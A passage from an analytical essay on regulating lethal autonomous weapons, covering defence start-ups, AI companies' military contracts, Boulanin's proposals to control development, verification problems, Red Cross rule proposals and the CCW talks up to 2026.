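Some arms makers no longer wait for a state to order a weapon before developing it. Anduril, an American company founded in 2017, develops weapons with its investors' money and then offers them to armed forces as finished products. It raised $2.5 billion in one funding round in June 2025. The rise of such companies weakens Boulanin's account of the economics, since private investors now take risks that older contractors avoided. It also supports his view that defence companies remain crucial, because Anduril specialises in work that he thought civilian companies would leave undone. Anduril still depends on governments to buy its weapons.

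The attitudes of civilian companies have also changed. Altmann and Sauer noted that Google had said it was not interested in military robotics and had sold Boston Dynamics. They also noted that Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company, had joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and that in August 2017 the heads of 116 AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, had urged the United Nations to do more about arms control.

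By 2025 much of this reluctance had gone. In February Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In July the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts were for AI in national security generally, so they are evidence that these companies were willing to work with the military, but not that they were developing autonomous weapons.

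In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the four companies, refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, while OpenAI reached its own agreement. Anthropic's objection is similar to Boulanin's point about the battlefield, in that a model can be excellent at civilian work and still be unfit to choose targets.

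A refusal of this kind matters most where the military needs the company's continuing help, for example with a large model that runs on the company's servers. It matters much less for small drones. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes a Swedish start-up's attack drones, which pick their targets with a small AI model on another of Nvidia's cheap modules, without human input or outside communications. This is weaker evidence than wreckage from a war, but the design is similar to that of the Russian drone. Neither drone needs a model from a leading laboratory, so those laboratories cannot prevent such weapons by withholding their models.

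## Where arms control could take hold

Boulanin's main recommendation is that if CCW delegates ever decide to monitor or regulate R&D that could lead to LAWS, they should focus on development, the last stage of R&D. A weapon's capabilities take concrete form at that stage, so regulators have something specific to examine. Controlling earlier research would be difficult and could harm civilian innovation, because basic work in AI and robotics usually has both civilian and military uses.

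The argument depends on civilian and military work diverging late in development. If they diverged early, a regulator could identify military projects in the laboratory and leave civilian ones alone. If they never diverged, controls at any stage would also affect civilian products. Boulanin's advice fits technologies that draw on the same science but become different products. Much depends on what monitoring would involve, but he doesn't specify whether it means inspections, declarations or something else.

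### How firm the line is

MIT already draws a similar line with its rule against taking military money for development. Stanford's policy of letting professors hire students of any nationality has a partly similar effect, because it can keep their teams out of sensitive military projects closed to some nationalities.

MIT's rule suggests that an institution can tell the stages apart well enough to base a policy on them. But the rule does not stop people from taking their knowledge from one stage to the next, as Marc Raibert did when he founded Boston Dynamics. This is a serious gap in a university's rule but would be a smaller one in a treaty, because a treaty would bind the state in which both the university and the company operate.

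A regulator would have to decide whether to count Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. It was built with military money and is experimental development, but it is not a weapon and may never become one. A regulator who looked only at development would miss applied research with a military purpose, such as DARPA's TRACE programme.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. Unlike university researchers, arms makers mostly don't publish their results, and the gaps in Boulanin's survey show how little some governments disclose. He is therefore advising states to watch the stage that outsiders can see least. States could agree to open it to one another, but they would need a strong reason.

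The development stage may also be very short. A stealth drone takes years of design and test flights, which foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of noticing. But developers can build a drone like those that attacked Zaporizhzhia from a commercial computer and a cheap airframe, without a shipyard or missile range. Boulanin's advice is therefore less useful for the small weapons likely to spread fastest than for large, expensive ones.

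### What inspectors would have to see

Two political scientists proposed an explanation in 2023 of why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others. They examined 24 weapon technologies in 29 historical episodes and concluded that control depends most on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

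States need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. But if the technology is also widely used, an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about valuable commercial products, so states refuse the inspections that an agreement would require. The political scientists call this combination a "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
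|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that relied on each state's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006 and spacecraft since 1970: no agreements to limit the weapons |

Long-range missiles show that a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. American negotiators wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos while space rockets still took off from open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

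Spacecraft are hard to cover in an arms control agreement because a vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle a civilian craft but could not work out how to prove that to the Soviets.

The political scientists expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Any sign that a system is military would probably be hidden in its code, and few states would show their code to a rival. This is a problem for Boulanin's recommendation, because inspections at the development end, where a weapon may become recognisable, would also reveal the most.

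Autonomous weapons add a problem that this theory does not measure. An inspector would have to distinguish weapons from each other, as well as from civilian products. A loitering munition that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and some models can work in either mode. Even an inspector with full access to the factory might not learn which mode an army intends to use.

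This pessimistic forecast is an extrapolation, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies. A treaty would also limit weapons rather than AI itself, and some weapons, such as anti-ship missiles, are clearly not civilian products. The forecast is most convincing for small drones.

States have also signed agreements without inspections. The same two political scientists count eight technologies, including lasers, for which states relied entirely on their own intelligence to check compliance. They consider the Biological Weapons Convention flawed because of its major verification problems, but states still agreed to it. Supporters of a treaty can fairly point to these precedents, but they would have to accept, as states did then, that some cheating might go unnoticed.

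The political scientists suggest regulating how states use a technology instead of whether they possess it. Investigators would then look for breaches on the battlefield, after the damage is done. The Zaporizhzhia attack shows that this can work, since the drones' code was unencrypted and investigators could read it. But an army could remove much of that evidence by encrypting its software.

### Rules on weapons and their use

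The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes rules of this kind. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of a strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), ICRC lawyers therefore argue that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Commanders can do this only if few outcomes are possible.

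The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, for example because the software keeps learning after activation. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of an operation. These weapons could operate only where no civilians are present, and a human supervisor would have to be able to intervene and switch them off. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for the same two bans in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

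The proposal does not limit civilian research. Its definition also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target a person has already selected, as well as software that only advises a human decision-maker. The Red Cross is still concerned with development, and points out that some of the most effective bans, including the one on blinding lasers, came before the weapons were in wide use.

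The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went further in 2016, seeking a ban on the development and production of LAWS as well as their use. This has something in common with Boulanin's advice, because a ban on developing a weapon also applies from the point where work on the military product begins. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, asks for new international law that ensures human control over force.

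SIPRI has moved towards limits on use as well. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a June 2020 report by SIPRI and the Red Cross that lists three types of control states need to combine. One type covers the weapon's settings, such as which targets it may attack. The article also argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the time of use. That is a limitation of Boulanin's recommendation, because the same weapon could be lawful against warships on the open sea and unlawful in a city, and nobody can determine which it will be by monitoring its production.

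The text of such a treaty would largely remove the fear of harming innovation. A carmaker could go on teaching computers to recognise pedestrians, because a car is not a weapon, and a university could publish the same research as before. Enforcement would still pose a risk. Inspectors in a civilian drone factory might learn trade secrets, and export controls on cheap computers would burden thousands of harmless buyers. A treaty without inspections or export controls would do very little harm to civilian innovation, but states would find it harder to enforce.

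States have one tool for controlling weapons at the development stage without foreign inspectors. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Its weakness is that each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

The governments that resist binding rules would leave civilian research alone too. The United States largely prefers that each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Russia and Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. These governments and the Red Cross disagree about how freely armed forces may develop and use the weapons.

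### Armed groups and civilian drones

Boulanin's second recommendation is for delegates to pay more attention to non-state groups that turn civilian robots into weapons. He called this an "imminent humanitarian risk" that the CCW talks had largely neglected. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen conceded that the subject lies outside the convention's traditional scope but still urged the expert group to spend time on it. They suggested looking at export controls and restraint by industry.

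Islamic State was already using drones as weapons when the paper came out. Two months earlier, in October 2016, one of its booby-trapped drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. The group also dropped grenades over Mosul from shop-bought quadcopters. In 2018 attackers sent two commercial drones carrying explosives towards Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech in Caracas. Hamas used small drones to bomb Israeli watchtowers on 7 October 2023.

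People steered these drones by remote control. According to Russia's defence ministry, the thirteen home-made drones that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 flew to coordinates stored in advance. That involved more autonomy than remote control, but people had still chosen the coordinates. None of these drones meets the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, so they are evidence that armed groups can adapt civilian technology quickly, but not that these groups have automated the choice of target.

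The Red Cross definition does cover mines, a much older weapon. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim's weight or movement sets them off. Armed groups have made their own mines for decades, so by this definition they already had autonomous weapons, but they have lacked ones that search for their victims. They could buy the civilian computer that Russia used for this. They would still have to train and test the software, though they might not care much about mistakes.

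Restraint by industry has had limited results, and companies can reverse it. In 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, programmed its products not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria, but users could bypass the block by altering the software. In January 2025 DJI replaced most such restrictions in the United States with warnings.

### Learning from civilian engineers

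The third recommendation is that delegates exchange experience with civilian industry, which had been working on several of the questions that held up the talks. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the International Organization for Standardization had already defined robotics terms, including "autonomy". America's road safety agency had adopted a scale for self-driving cars that runs from full control by the driver to full autonomy. Carmakers were also arguing about human control. Toyota and BMW wanted the car to share control with its driver, while Google wanted to do without the driver.

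These comparisons help up to a point. The scale for cars measures how much of the driving the machine does, but no such scale can show what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, which the Red Cross also wants to know. Testing looks more promising, because aircraft makers have procedures for verifying advanced automated systems, and governments could draw on them in Article 36 reviews. But Boulanin notes that engineers still lacked a proper method for testing complex autonomous systems, and civilian tests do not normally include an enemy.

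SIPRI later took up the exchange itself. In 2020 Boulanin and two colleagues published a study of responsible research and innovation in AI, and SIPRI then joined the UN's disarmament office in an EU-funded programme that teaches young AI researchers how others could misuse their work. This work reaches the early stages of research that Boulanin wanted to protect from regulation. Persuading researchers to think about misuse is much less likely to hinder innovation than controls would be, but it does little to stop a government that wants a weapon.

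### What states agreed between 2017 and 2026

Boulanin and Verbruggen ended their 2017 report with eight recommendations. One was to investigate how states could monitor or control lethal uses of autonomy without inhibiting civilian innovation. This is more tentative than the 2016 study's advice on where delegates should focus, although the body of the 2017 report repeats that advice. They also urged delegates to discuss autonomy in weapon systems rather than LAWS as a category, and to ask how autonomy changes human control instead of focusing on "full" autonomy.

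In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One, which reflects the delegates' earlier worry, is that measures taken under the CCW should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies. It does not specify the stage of R&D at which control may begin, so states have neither adopted nor rejected Boulanin's main recommendation. Another is that when states develop or buy new weapons, they should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them. This principle does not cover the conversion of civilian drones.

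The principles are not binding, and pressure for a treaty grew. Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In October 2026 fifty states called for a strict mandate for experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol that year. Germany and France, which had not supported a ban in 2016, were among the fifty. Halfway through the review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

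That was a large majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. Supporters of a treaty first accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were out of the text. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of who was to blame reflects that.

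States at UN talks agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it less favorably.

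According to the Associated Press, Russia, the United States and other leading developers resisted because they wanted fewer restrictions on the weapons themselves. Neither the Associated Press nor Løvold mentions any state that objected in order to protect civilian innovation. Better evidence about civilian research would probably not have changed the developers' position.

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. States banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, through a separate treaty that no single government could veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.
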